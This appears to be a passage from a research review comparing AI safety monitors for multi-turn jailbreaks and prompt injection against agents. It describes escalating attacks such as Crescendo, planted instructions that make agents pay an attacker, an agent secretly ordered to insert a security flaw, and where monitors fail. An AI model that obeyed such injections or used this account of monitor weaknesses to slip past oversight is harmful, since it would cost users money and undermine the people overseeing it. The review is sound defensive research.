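*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the model that answers the user instead of using a separate monitor. Before each reply, the model reads the whole conversation and writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. It lists any of 11 signs of manipulation it finds, such as gradual escalation or splitting up a task. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Last, it gives a risk score from 1 to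 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers in general terms at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

Rating both the innocent and the hostile reading is meant to handle explanations that may or may not be true. The list of signs includes a claimed research purpose only when the request would be suspicious without it. The same stated reason can therefore support the innocent reading of a student's request and the hostile reading of a dangerous one.

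Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones, and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example assessments. The researchers first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate risk scores, correctly identified signs, and suitable replies.

They tested the result with seven multi-turn jailbreak methods, two of them absent from the training data, on 120 harmful requests. They also measured how often each defence fully answered harmless prompts that sound harmful:

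| Defence | Average attack success rate | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, given the whole conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| NBF, a filter on the conversation's path through embedding space | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard, trained on multi-turn attacks | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Self-Reminder, a safety prompt | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Red-Queen-Guard, trained on multi-turn attacks | 37.5% | 78.8% |
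| STAIR, trained to reason about single prompts | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE also had the lowest attack success rate on both unfamiliar methods, with 20.0% on the first and 19.2% on the second, where STAIR had 20.0%. The same training cut the average attack success rate on another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

These are large improvements, but it is hard to tell how much of them comes from the history. Llama Guard 3 received the whole conversation and instructions to consider where it was heading, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. STAIR's safety training included no multi-turn jailbreaks, yet it stopped more attacks than the defences designed for them, though it also failed to answer nearly half of the harmless prompts. TRACE also helped when there was no history. It cut the attack success rate from 90.8% to 38.3% against an attacker with ten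 separate single-message attempts per request, so some of its advantage must come from better judgement of individual messages.

Miah and colleagues report that TRACE recorded signs of manipulation on 4% of first turns in attack conversations and 85% of seventh turns. The rise could come from the accumulated history or from the messages themselves, since an attacker who escalates eventually has to ask for something close to the real goal. Giving TRACE only the latest message and measuring how much protection is lost would test directly whether it needs the earlier turns, but they didn't run that test.

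The false-alarm results are also incomplete. TRACE found almost no signs of manipulation in harmless conversations, but the 93.3% figure comes from single prompts. The study gives no refusal rate for the harder case of a long, innocent conversation about a sensitive subject, such as a nurse asking a series of questions about overdoses.

A defence can make attacks less successful while refusing many more harmless prompts, as happened with another version of TRACE. Miah and colleagues simplified the reward for suitable replies and left the harmless sensitive conversations out of the reinforcement learning. The attack success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8% on one attack method, but refusals rose from 7.0% to 36.7% on the larger set of harmless prompts. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a refusal rate from comparable conversations.

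### From jailbreaks to injection

All three studies concern jailbreaks and other misuse by the user, and none reports results for prompt injection. The argument for monitoring earlier turns applies most easily to direct injection, where the attacker also types the messages and can spread an aim across them, as the quiz contestant did. The closest category to injection in Mishra and colleagues' list is "context poisoning", in which someone plants misleading instructions in the history that affect later replies. Their generated test conversations don't include it.

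In indirect injection, the whole instruction often arrives in one web page or email, so a monitor that reads only that text has a chance of catching it. In these cases, the conversation history is useful mainly as a record of what the user asked for.

The warning signs may not carry over either. An agent can follow a planted request to rank one hotel first without revealing anything sensitive or becoming less inclined to refuse. Drift is a more promising sign, since a hijacked agent may suddenly start an unrelated task. But a monitor that looks for drift would miss the hotel request, and harmless conversations can also drift far, as the ShareGPT chats show.

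## Does the same detector do better or worse with history added?

To find out whether history helps, researchers have to run the same detector twice on the same conversations and change only how much of each one it reads. Two studies from late 2026 do this in detail, and in most of their tests the detector did worse with more history. Both studies tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, so their results apply to prompt injection only by analogy. Their results also conflict with those of Qiu and Li, whose jailbreak detector raised fewer false alarms when it read the earlier messages.

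### A score from the model's gradients

In the first study, Sheta and colleagues used their sliding-window scanner, which gives a conversation the highest score of any window of *W* user messages. They took the score from *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it for single prompts.

GradSafe detects attacks using gradients from the model under attack. A model's loss on a text measures how improbable the text is according to the model. The gradient of the loss has one number per parameter, which shows how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Xie and colleagues computed gradients for the reply "Sure" after various prompts. On certain parameters, the gradients for different harmful prompts pointed in similar directions, while those for harmless prompts pointed elsewhere.

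They found those parameters with only two harmful and two harmless prompts. They split the gradients of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column of one matrix. For each slice, they averaged the gradients of the two harmful prompts to get a reference. They kept the slices where the harmful prompts' gradients matched the reference much better than the harmless prompts' gradients did. These were about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns.

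To measure the match they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The score of a text *x* is

*S*(*x*) = cos(gradient of the loss on "Sure" after *x*, reference gradient),

and a higher score means greater suspicion. On a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe caught 67% of the unsafe ones and an early version of Llama Guard caught 40%, with about three-quarters of flags right for both. GradSafe can run before the model writes a reply. It requires access to the model's parameters, though, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use it.

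With *W* = 1, the sliding-window scanner still checks every user message, one at a time. For the full-history version, Sheta and colleagues joined all the user messages and scored them once. The experiment therefore compares judging messages separately with judging them joined together.

### Separate messages beat the whole conversation

The attacks came from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced testers tried to jailbreak models that had recent defences, using an ordinary chat window and mostly with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. They produced 537 successful attacks, with an average of 5.4 user messages each. The published collection leaves out the models' replies, which made no difference here because the scanner reads only user messages.

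For harmless conversations, Sheta and colleagues used 2,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They left out chats with only one user message and matched the rest to the attacks by length. Without length matching, longer conversations would have tended to score higher because their maximum was taken over more windows.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the model, the detector got worse as the window grew:

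| User messages scored together | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 0.787 | 42.3% |
| 3 | 0.761 | 40.0% |
| All | 0.738 | 32.0% |

Windows of seven messages did about as badly as the whole history, with an AUROC of 0.736. The difference in AUROC between one message and three is 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.064), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss of recall matters more in practice. At a 10% false-positive rate, an operator would catch about half of the attacks by scoring messages separately and about a third by scoring them all together.

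The absolute numbers may be too pessimistic. Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates and other attack-like text in the WildChat sample, and they kept these chats in the harmless group as part of real traffic. Some of the false alarms may therefore be correct detections. This could also help explain why Llama Guard 3 8B did worse than guessing on the same data, with AUROCs of 0.453 on three-message windows and 0.441 on the full set of user messages. Sheta and colleagues attribute that result to the task, because Llama Guard classifies harmful content and most of these attacks hide their aim until the model replies.

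The testers labelled each attack with its main tactic. For the 32 attacks labelled "injection", AUROC fell from 0.904 with one message to 0.865 with seven. Li, Han and colleagues define "injection" as giving the model a specific input to get a particular outcome in its response. The label is misleading because an attacker can jailbreak a model this way without overriding a developer's or user's instructions. A difference of 0.04 across only 32 attacks is also weak evidence.

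Adding history lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.801 to 0.701 on the 109 attacks in which each message seems harmless but the series adds up to a harmful request. This was the largest drop of any tactic, and it is surprising because history should help most with these attacks. Since the detector scored 0.801 without history, many of these attacks must contain at least one message that stands out by itself. The detector would probably find much less in an attack like the quiz contestant's, in which every message is an ordinary geography question.

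### Does dilution explain the loss?

Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution. An attack often has one or two revealing messages among several harmless ones. When the scanner joins the messages, the harmless ones pull the gradient away from the reference direction, which lowers the score.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the revealing message contributes a gradient that points exactly along the reference, and each of *k* harmless messages contributes one of equal size in its own unrelated direction. The cosine similarity of the total with the reference is then

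1 / √(1 + *k*).

The value falls from 1 with no harmless messages to 0.71 with one, 0.5 with three and 0.33 with eight. A real gradient for joined text is not the sum of the gradients for its parts, so the true decline could be faster or slower.

If dilution is the cause, adding the full history should lower AUROC more in longer conversations, and it does. Among conversations with at least seven user messages, AUROC was 0.862 for separate messages and 0.741 for the full history, a gap of 0.12 compared with 0.07 overall. In these longer conversations, the detector did as well on pairs of messages as on single ones.

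If harmless messages only added unrelated noise, removing their contribution should restore the signal. Sheta and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline computed from the context, in three versions, and AUROC fell from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717. They also estimated the directions typical of harmless conversations and removed them, which lowered AUROC from 0.779 to 0.704 on a smaller sample. Building a new reference from multi-turn attacks didn't help either, although they tested it on only 20 attacks and 20 harmless chats. They conclude that the gradients of harmless conversation overlap with the attack signal, so removing those gradients also removes part of the signal.

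#### Attacks that escalate gradually

Dilution fits even less well when the attacks come from Crescendo, the automated method that starts with innocent questions and escalates. Sheta and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model attack Llama 3.1 8B in this way with 200 harmful aims. It succeeded 149 times, after about three user messages on average. (The other 51 runs crashed.) They compared the successful attacks with the same 2,000 WildChat conversations:

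| User messages scored together | AUROC, human-written attacks | AUROC, successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 |

When the detector scored one message at a time, it could not distinguish the attacks from real chats. Longer windows made the result worse, lowering AUROC to 0.305, which means the detector systematically scored harmless chats higher than attacks. Dilution by unrelated text would not explain this, since there was no signal to dilute and dilution should only pull AUROC towards 0.5.

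Sheta and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Crescendo's messages are neutral and formal, while real users sometimes write about emotional or sensitive subjects in ways that resemble an attack. The harmful content also tends to appear in the model's replies, which the scanner never reads. A monitor with access to the replies might do much better, but they didn't test one.

Length could account for part of the gap. The WildChat chats were matched to the human-written attacks, which average over five user messages, so the chats were probably longer than the Crescendo attacks and had more windows that could produce a high score. Length can't explain the whole gap, because the full-history version gives each conversation only one score and still had an AUROC of 0.316.

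#### A different result on Qwen

Sheta and colleagues then repeated the main experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using a reference gradient computed for that model. Scoring the whole history now gave the highest AUROC, 0.591, compared with 0.561 for single messages. Sliding windows gave values between 0.555 and 0.573, with no clear trend. They acknowledge that the dilution explanation does not extend to Qwen.

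This is only weak evidence that history helps on Qwen. The confidence intervals for the whole history (0.567 to 0.616) and for single messages (0.535 to 0.589) overlap. At a 10% false-positive rate, recall is lower with the whole history (9.7%) than with single messages (14.5%), and flagging conversations at random would catch 10%. It is safer to conclude that the detector hardly works on Qwen with any view, so there is little signal for extra context to strengthen or weaken.

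Dilution is therefore still a plausible explanation when human-written attacks contain a few revealing messages that the detector can recognise. It doesn't explain what happens when the detector finds no revealing message.

### A threshold that flagged 91% of real chats

The choice of harmless conversations affected the results much more than the size of the window did. Before using WildChat, Sheta and colleagues tested the scanner against 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote about topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies. With three-message windows, AUROC was 0.984 on these synthetic conversations and 0.761 on WildChat. With the full history, AUROC was 0.978 on the synthetic set, so a researcher with only that data would have concluded that the detector was nearly perfect and that it hardly mattered whether it saw three messages or the full history.

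They then chose a threshold on the synthetic data and applied it to real, ordinary conversations from WildChat. With three-message windows, the detector flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the WildChat ones. With the full history, it flagged 15.3% and 90.7%. A company that relied on the synthetic test would have greatly underestimated how often the monitor flags ordinary conversations.

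The synthetic chats were easier for the scanner in two ways. They were polished and stayed on innocuous subjects, whereas real users write about upsetting topics, paste in odd formatting and set up role-play. They were also mostly two turns long, so the scanner had fewer chances to produce a high score on them than on the attacks. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the other differences.

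The way Sheta and colleagues picked the threshold probably made the transfer worse. They maximised F1, which balances recall against the share of flags that are correct. The synthetic test had almost three attacks for every harmless conversation, so even a lenient threshold produced mostly correct flags. Their figures imply that the detector caught about 98% of the attacks. A service where attacks are rare would need a much stricter threshold.

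The threshold also failed to transfer to another model. When applied to Qwen, the Llama 3.1 threshold flagged between 39% and 83% of the WildChat conversations, depending on the view. The threshold is a cosine similarity value, and there is no reason for that value to mean the same thing in a model with different parameters.

### Conf-Guard and what it guarantees

The second comparison comes from *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026), which presents a method for choosing the threshold of a monitor that checks a conversation turn by turn. The method works with any detector that gives a score, and *Conf-Guard* happens to test one detector with and without history.

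Their scores run in the opposite direction from GradSafe's, so a low score means greater suspicion. After the model has drafted a reply, the detector computes a score *s* from the conversation up to that turn. If the score is at or below a threshold λ, Conf-Guard withholds the reply and ends the conversation. The last turn that the user sees is therefore

τ = (first turn *t* at which *s*(turns 1 to *t*) ≤ λ) − 1.

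If the score never drops that low, the conversation runs to its natural end. One variant saves compute by having the detector judge the user's message before the model drafts a reply.

To set λ, the operator collects *n* attack conversations and marks the first jailbroken reply in each. The operator also chooses γ, the share of attacks that the monitor should stop before the user sees a jailbroken reply. Conf-Guard then takes the lowest λ that stops at least (*n* + 1)γ of the *n* attacks in time. With 99 attacks and a target of 95%, that means at least 95 attacks.

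The method guarantees that the monitor will stop a new attack in time with probability at least γ. Each of the 99 attacks has a lowest threshold that would have stopped it in time, and λ is the 95th smallest of these thresholds. If the new attack is drawn in the same way as the others, its own lowest threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and λ is high enough to stop the attack in 95 of them.

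The argument makes no assumption about how good the detector is. Even a useless detector can meet the guarantee by ending almost every conversation, so the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. With fewer than 19 attacks, the only threshold that guarantees 95% is one that ends every conversation immediately.

Zhang and colleagues used the same collection of human-written attacks as Sheta and colleagues and instructed the model under attack to comply. When they limited false refusals to 5% of harmless conversations, the most effective combination of detector and stopping rule they tested was guaranteed to stop only about 45% of the attacks.

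#### Exchangeable conversations

The counting argument relies on exchangeability. A set of conversations is exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, so nothing about the new attack identifies it as the new one. This condition applies to whole conversations, not to the turns within them, so an attacker can learn from each reply and change tactics during a conversation without breaking the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who hires attackers at random from a fixed pool, both for calibration and for the later test.

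Real attackers invent new methods after the operator has set the threshold, and they may choose them because the monitor misses them. Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by calibrating on ten attack strategies and evaluating on three others, including Crescendo. The guarantee held for most detectors but failed for some. Results from Sheta and colleagues suggest the failure could be severe, since their detector had a useful signal on human-written attacks but none on Crescendo.

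The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A single set can give a threshold that stops fewer attacks than this probability implies, and this is more likely when the set is small.

### Llama Guard 3 with and without history

Zhang and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. They generated most of the test conversations by having one language model attack another with 13 known strategies. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. They ran each pair once with the target behaving normally and once with the target instructed to comply on the last turn, which makes it easier to see what the monitor itself stops. Three human annotators checked a sample of the labels and agreed with them 95.5% of the time on average.

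They also made two test sets from human conversations. For the attacks, they used the user messages from the human-written attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate new replies. The harmless chats came from WildChat.

The table gives the share of attack conversations in which the user saw at least one jailbroken reply, with the threshold set so that the monitor ended 5% of harmless conversations:

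| Test conversations | Attack success without history | Attack success with history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 22.6% | 60.6% |
| Gemini, told to comply | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT | 22.1% | 42.8% |
| GPT, told to comply | 28.4% | 59.1% |
| Human-written attacks | 40.7% | 37.2% |
| Human-written attacks, told to comply | 68.5% | 69.7% |

History made the monitor worse on all four synthetic sets, by 21 to 38 percentage points. Each synthetic figure has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so chance can't explain gaps that large. Attack success was also higher with history at every false-refusal rate from 1% to 15%, so the result doesn't depend on the 5% limit.

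Adding history made almost no difference on the human-written attacks. The test sets had fewer than 90 attacks each and margins of error of about 10 points, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected. The monitor was also too weak for history to make it much worse. In the first human-written set, the target model refused about half of the attacks on its own, and the monitor reduced attack success from 51% to about 40% with or without history.

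The pattern was similar when the detector judged the user's message before any reply. On the synthetic sets, history raised the share of attacks that got past the first malicious message from 59–70% to about 86%. On the human-written sets, it lowered that share by two or three points. History helped more at a 1% false-refusal rate, where the share fell from 99% to about 86%. But 1% of fewer than 90 harmless conversations is less than one conversation, so that threshold depends on the one harmless conversation that looked most suspicious.

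#### Why the earlier turns might hurt

Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies a message as safe or unsafe. It doesn't compare a gradient with a reference, so gradient dilution can't explain these results. The prompt format in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* includes the conversation but limits the assessment to the last message from the user or the assistant. Adding history should therefore change the context for the judgement but not the message being judged.

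The result is also odd because, according to Zhang and colleagues, Meta designed Llama Guard 3 for detection with the conversation history. They use this to explain why one of their own additions worked less well without the history, but they don't explain why the original detector did so much better on single turns.

Adding history could make the detector miss more attacks in at least two ways. Several innocent turns may make a harmful request look like a natural next step, so the detector gives it a lower suspicion score. Or the longer input may make a small model's scores more erratic, so some harmless conversations look suspicious and the operator has to loosen the threshold to keep false refusals within 5%. Zhang and colleagues report only the combined effect. Comparing the scores of attacks and harmless conversations separately would show which of these happened.

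The choice of detector mattered at least as much as whether it had the history. WildGuard, another safety classifier, read only one turn at a time, but on three of the four synthetic sets it let through far fewer attacks than Llama Guard 3 did with or without history. On the GPT conversations, for example, attack success was 5.8% with WildGuard and 22.1% with Llama Guard 3 when it had no history.

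Zhang and colleagues improved most of the detectors further by adding a second score that also ignores the history. It measures how far the newest reply, or the newest message if the check runs before the reply, is from the five most similar turns in a harmless collection. This can work because an attack that builds up slowly still has to end in a reply containing the forbidden content.

### What the two comparisons share

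Both studies used the same human-written attacks and took their harmless chats from WildChat. The gradient detector's AUROC fell by 0.07 when it read all the user messages, while Llama Guard 3's barely fell. So how much history hurts detection depends on the detector, and for the gradient method also on the model whose gradients it uses.

Both studies found that adding history can make a detector substantially worse, even when the added text comes from the same conversation. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector will ignore irrelevant text. These results don't support checking only the latest message, because in both studies the version without history still checked every turn separately and flagged the conversation if any turn looked suspicious enough.

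The result may apply only to weak detectors. The two that lost accuracy were a method designed for single prompts, running on an 8-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter classifier. Mishra and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard almost perfectly separated human-written attacks from real chats when it read full transcripts, but they never ran it on separate turns. Neither of the newer studies tested a large general-purpose model on both full transcripts and separate turns. Such a model might lose no accuracy from reading the history, or might gain some.

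A detector may do best on text like the text it was built from, which could help explain the exception Qiu and Li found. Their attackers replaced words with a code and spread the instructions over several messages. Their detector had learned from complete prompts, so joining the messages made the input more like its training data. GradSafe's reference also comes from complete prompts, but a single message in an ordinary conversation already resembles one, and joining several makes the input less similar. This can't fully explain the results either, since Meta's format for Llama Guard 3 allows for whole conversations and adding history still made the detector do worse.

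For indirect injection, the closest parallel to dilution is a short instruction planted in a long web page or a long series of tool results. A monitor that scores everything together could miss it for much the same reason. But a monitor that scores each piece separately loses the record of what the user asked for, which isn't a problem in jailbreak detection.

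## What must a monitor see to catch an injected agent?

A monitor for indirect injection can judge either the text that reaches the agent or what the agent does next. Experiments from 2026 compare the two on injected agents and test whether the conversation history helps, which reduces the need to reason by analogy from jailbreaks.

### AgentDojo and the traces built from it

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated settings. Testers pair a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal, and plant the attacker's instruction in material the agent will read while doing the user's task. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill also contains an instruction to send money to someone else. In the strongest attack, the planted message is written to look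 as if it came from the user. AgentDojo checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

There are 949 such pairs. Adding one clean run for each of the 97 user tasks gives 1,046, exactly the number of AgentDojo traces in OpenAI's Guardrails benchmark. That mix probably explains why so few of the traces were harmless.

AgentDojo scores agents, so Pramod and colleagues had to adapt it to score monitors. They took published AgentDojo runs that used the strongest attack and cut most of them just after the injection arrived. Then they had Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, write the rest, including the simulated tool results. The original endings were of limited use because the best agents had mostly refused, which left few successful attacks. For 947 of the pairs, Gemma wrote up to three endings:

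| What the agent does after reading the injection | Traces | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the attacker's task, then the user's | 938 | Attack |
| Carries out the attacker's task and drops the user's | 943 | Attack |
| Ignores the injection and finishes the user's task | 947 | Harmless |

These 2,828 traces are the injection part of a benchmark of about 6,200. The rest cover decomposition attacks, where the user splits up a harmful task.

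### Judging the action or the content

Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on the benchmark. Two of them use the same language model and give it the full conversation, but differ in what the model rates. After every message, the content monitor rates how malicious the overall intention of the tasks is, from 1 to 10. The action monitor runs only after the agent's messages and rates how malicious the agent's current action is, using the rest of the conversation as context. A trace's score is the highest rating it receives.

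With Gemma as the monitor, judging content gave an AUROC of 0.521 for detecting injection, and judging the action gave 0.985. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, the AUROCs were 0.685 and 0.992. Nine other content prompts, all from earlier work on decomposition attacks, scored between 0.50 and 0.62 on the two models.

This happens because every trace contains an injection, even the harmless ones (see the table of endings). A monitor that judges content finds the malicious instruction in both harmful and harmless traces and rates both highly. Gemma's content monitor gave the maximum score of 10 to 63% of the harmless traces, so no usable threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 63%. Even a perfect detector of injected text would fail this test, because it would give every trace the same top score. Its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, counting ties as half.

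A content monitor can notice injections and still score 0.52, because noticing an injection doesn't reveal whether the agent obeyed it, and Pramod and colleagues count only obedience as harm. Whether that is the right standard depends on what the operator does with a flag. If an agent resists 99% of injections and the service halts at every injection it finds, 99 of every 100 halts interrupt an agent that would have resisted. Anyone able to plant text could then stop the agent at will. But an operator who wants to find hostile web pages, or to remove injections before the agent reads them, would want flags even for injections the agent would resist.

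The ready-made safety classifiers also did worse on injection than on decomposition attacks, even though they read the agent's side of the conversation. Llama Guard 4's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.803, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Replacing Llama Guard's list of harm categories with the benchmark's own policy made no difference on injection. These classifiers sort text by type of harm, and none of their categories covers an assistant that acts on an instruction its user never gave.

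### Does the action monitor need the conversation?

The same benchmark includes the comparison that was missing from the jailbreak studies: general-purpose language models, some of them large, that judge the same actions with and without the history. One monitor reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it. The other reads the whole conversation up to that point and also rates only the current action. The table gives their results on injection, with recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

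| Monitor model | AUROC, current message | AUROC, full conversation | Recall, current message | Recall, full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.848 | 0.814 | 59.1% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.881 | 0.919 | 59.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.874 | 0.959 | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.918 | 0.984 | 75.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.923 | 0.992 | 80.1% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.906 | 0.917 | 73.2% | 73.6% |
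| Gemma 4 26B | 0.921 | 0.985 | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.908 | 0.943 | 71.1% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.910 | 0.976 | 67.0% | 97.3% |

The history raised AUROC on eight of the nine models, and on five of them it raised recall by 18 percentage points or more. With Gemma, the current-message monitor missed about 350 of the 1,881 attacks, and the full-conversation monitor missed about six. This is likely because a message announcing a payment looks ordinary on its own, and the monitor can only detect that something is wrong if it also has the user's request for a summary of last month's spending.

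The exception is the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, which did worse with the history. That fits the earlier jailbreak results, where the detectors that lost accuracy were also fairly weak. But size can't be the whole explanation, because it did better with the history on decomposition attacks (0.901 against 0.863). On injection, its content monitor had the best AUROC of any model's (0.711) and its action monitor had the worst, so perhaps the model gives partly the same answer to both monitors' questions. If so, the injected text in the history would raise its scores for agents that had ignored the injection.

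The comparison doesn't show whether the full conversation helps because it contains the user's request, the agent's earlier steps or the injection itself. None of the 17 configurations matches the input to Claude Code's classifier, which leaves out tool results, so it is unclear how much detection Anthropic loses by hiding injections from the classifier. If most of the benefit comes from seeing the user's request, the loss would be small.

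#### How far the result can be trusted

The test was probably easier than real monitoring, partly because Pramod and colleagues kept an attack trace only if the agent's first message responding to the injection named the attacker's target or stated that it was following the embedded instruction. A real hijacked agent might call the tool without explaining why. That would probably hurt the current-message monitor most, since it sees only that message.

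The test also gives no false-positive rate for ordinary tool results, which make up nearly all real traffic, because all the harmless traces contain a resisted injection. The rate on clean traffic could well be lower, since it contains less to arouse suspicion. But a 10% limit on false positives is loose, and the scores are too coarse to tighten it much. For Gemma, Pramod and colleagues looked at the content monitor and both action monitors on both kinds of attack, and in five of these six cases no threshold kept the false-positive rate within 2%.

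The full-conversation monitor reached 99.7% recall with a threshold of 1.2 on the scale from 1 to 10. Each score is the average of five ratings, so the monitor flags an action if one rating is a 2 and the other four are 1s. This threshold works here because most agents that ignored the injection scored the minimum throughout, but it could easily flag a slightly odd but innocent action.

Every injection in the test gives the agent a new task. Pramod and colleagues distinguish these from injections that feed the agent false information while it carries on with the user's task, which they didn't test. The planted hotel review is closer to the second kind, so these results don't show whether an action monitor would catch it.

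In a test of whether rewording could hide an attack, a language model rewrote the planted text and the agent's commentary in 40 injection traces that the full-conversation action monitor had caught. The monitor still caught all 40 at the 10% threshold, but missed two with the threshold at 5. The agent's tool calls stayed the same, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who can change what the agent does.

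#### A case where memory made no difference

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing systems of several agents, found no benefit from showing a monitor the agent's history. They gave one coding agent secret orders to insert a security flaw while it fixed a bug. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 72% of runs. A monitor that judged each message and tool call with no memory cut this to 12%, and so did one that also read the agent's full history. Both used the same small model, GPT-5 Nano. The margin of error around the 12% is wide, from about 6% to 24%, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The main comparison covered compromised agents, colluding agents and misuse by the user, but not prompt injection, which the framework also supports. The result may also reflect the type of harm, because a monitor can sometimes spot a security flaw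 from the code alone, but it can't tell whether a payment is suspicious without knowing whether anyone asked for it.

### Flagging the attack in time

AUROC and recall give a monitor credit for a flag anywhere in a trace, even after the money has gone. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measure when the first flag comes. They define a harm window, which opens at the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and closes at the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal. If *E* is the opening message, *X* is the closing one and *F* is the first message the monitor flags, then

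timing score = share of attack traces in which *E* ≤ *F* ≤ *X*.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill (message 1). The agent opens the bill's file (2), which arrives with an injection in it (3). The agent writes that it will send money to the attacker's account (4), calls the transfer tool (5), and receives a confirmation (6). The harm window is messages 4 and 5. A monitor earns no credit if its first flag comes early, at message 3, or late, at message 6.

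In the injection traces, the window has a median length of two messages and never exceeds three, because the agent does nothing harmful before it reads the injection and then acts on it at once. In decomposition attacks, the window has a median length of ten messages and can reach 60, because the agent often does some harm well before the final request.

The window is so short that a monitor has almost no time to gather evidence. Even so, with Gemma, the full-conversation action monitor raised its first flag inside the window in 95% of injection traces, compared with 62% for the current-message monitor. These figures use the best threshold for each monitor, chosen on the test data. The full-conversation monitor did almost as well with a threshold set in advance on separate traces, flagging 94.0% of attacks in time, 4.8% early and 0.9% late, and missing 0.3%.

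History had a mixed effect on timing in decomposition attacks, where the user is the attacker. With a threshold set in advance, Gemma's first flag fell inside the window in 33% of attacks when it read only the current message and in 21% when it read the full history. It caught more attacks with the history but flagged 74% of them before the window opened, up from 44%. Qwen3.6's first flag fell inside the window slightly more often with the history (40%) than without it (36%). Many early flags were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them, from three monitors, and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing email that the agent hadn't yet sent.

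One debatable consequence of the timing score is that a filter that blocked the poisoned file at message 3 would score zero, even though it would prevent the whole attack. Pramod and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that only the agent can turn an injection into harm. When they started the scoring window one message earlier, to include the tool result that carries the injection, the content monitors with a usable threshold scored only 5–8%, because most of their flags came before the injection arrived. But those monitors looked for a malicious goal behind the tasks. None of the 17 configurations was a dedicated injection detector like PromptShield, which might have flagged the right message.

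### Reading only the passages behind an action

A monitor might get the benefit of the history without reading all of it. In one of the 17 configurations, a model first reads the full conversation and copies out at least five quotes that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. The model then scores the agent from only the user's first message and those quotes. With Gemma, this configuration had an AUROC of 0.990 on injection, compared with 0.985 for the monitor that scored the full conversation directly. With Qwen3.6, it had 0.987, compared with 0.992. A selection of the history was evidently enough for scoring, although a model still had to read the full conversation to choose the quotes.

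*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) selects passages more mechanically. Its monitor traces the agent's action back to a few passages and has a second model judge them against a written list of rules. The paper argues that existing injection detectors get worse as the context gets longer and rarely have explicit rules about what an injection is.

The tracing uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. Each attention weight measures how strongly one token draws on another. AgentWatcher joins everything the agent has read from outside sources into one text and puts it between the user's task and the agent's latest action. It then runs a language model over the whole sequence once. By default this is Llama 3.1 8B, so the method also works when the agent itself is a closed commercial model. For each token *i* in the outside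 text,

importance(*i*) = average of attention(*j* → *i*) over all layers, all attention heads and all tokens *j* in the action.

Attention to single tokens is a noisy guide to where an injection is, because some of its words may get little attention while a nearby full stop gets a lot. Models tend to gather information about a stretch of text in a few such tokens. AgentWatcher therefore averages importance over every run of ten tokens, picks the run with the highest average, and keeps it with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, which total 630 tokens, or roughly a page. If the outside text is shorter than that, AgentWatcher keeps all of it. Earlier methods cut the text into fixed pieces, which could split an injection in two.

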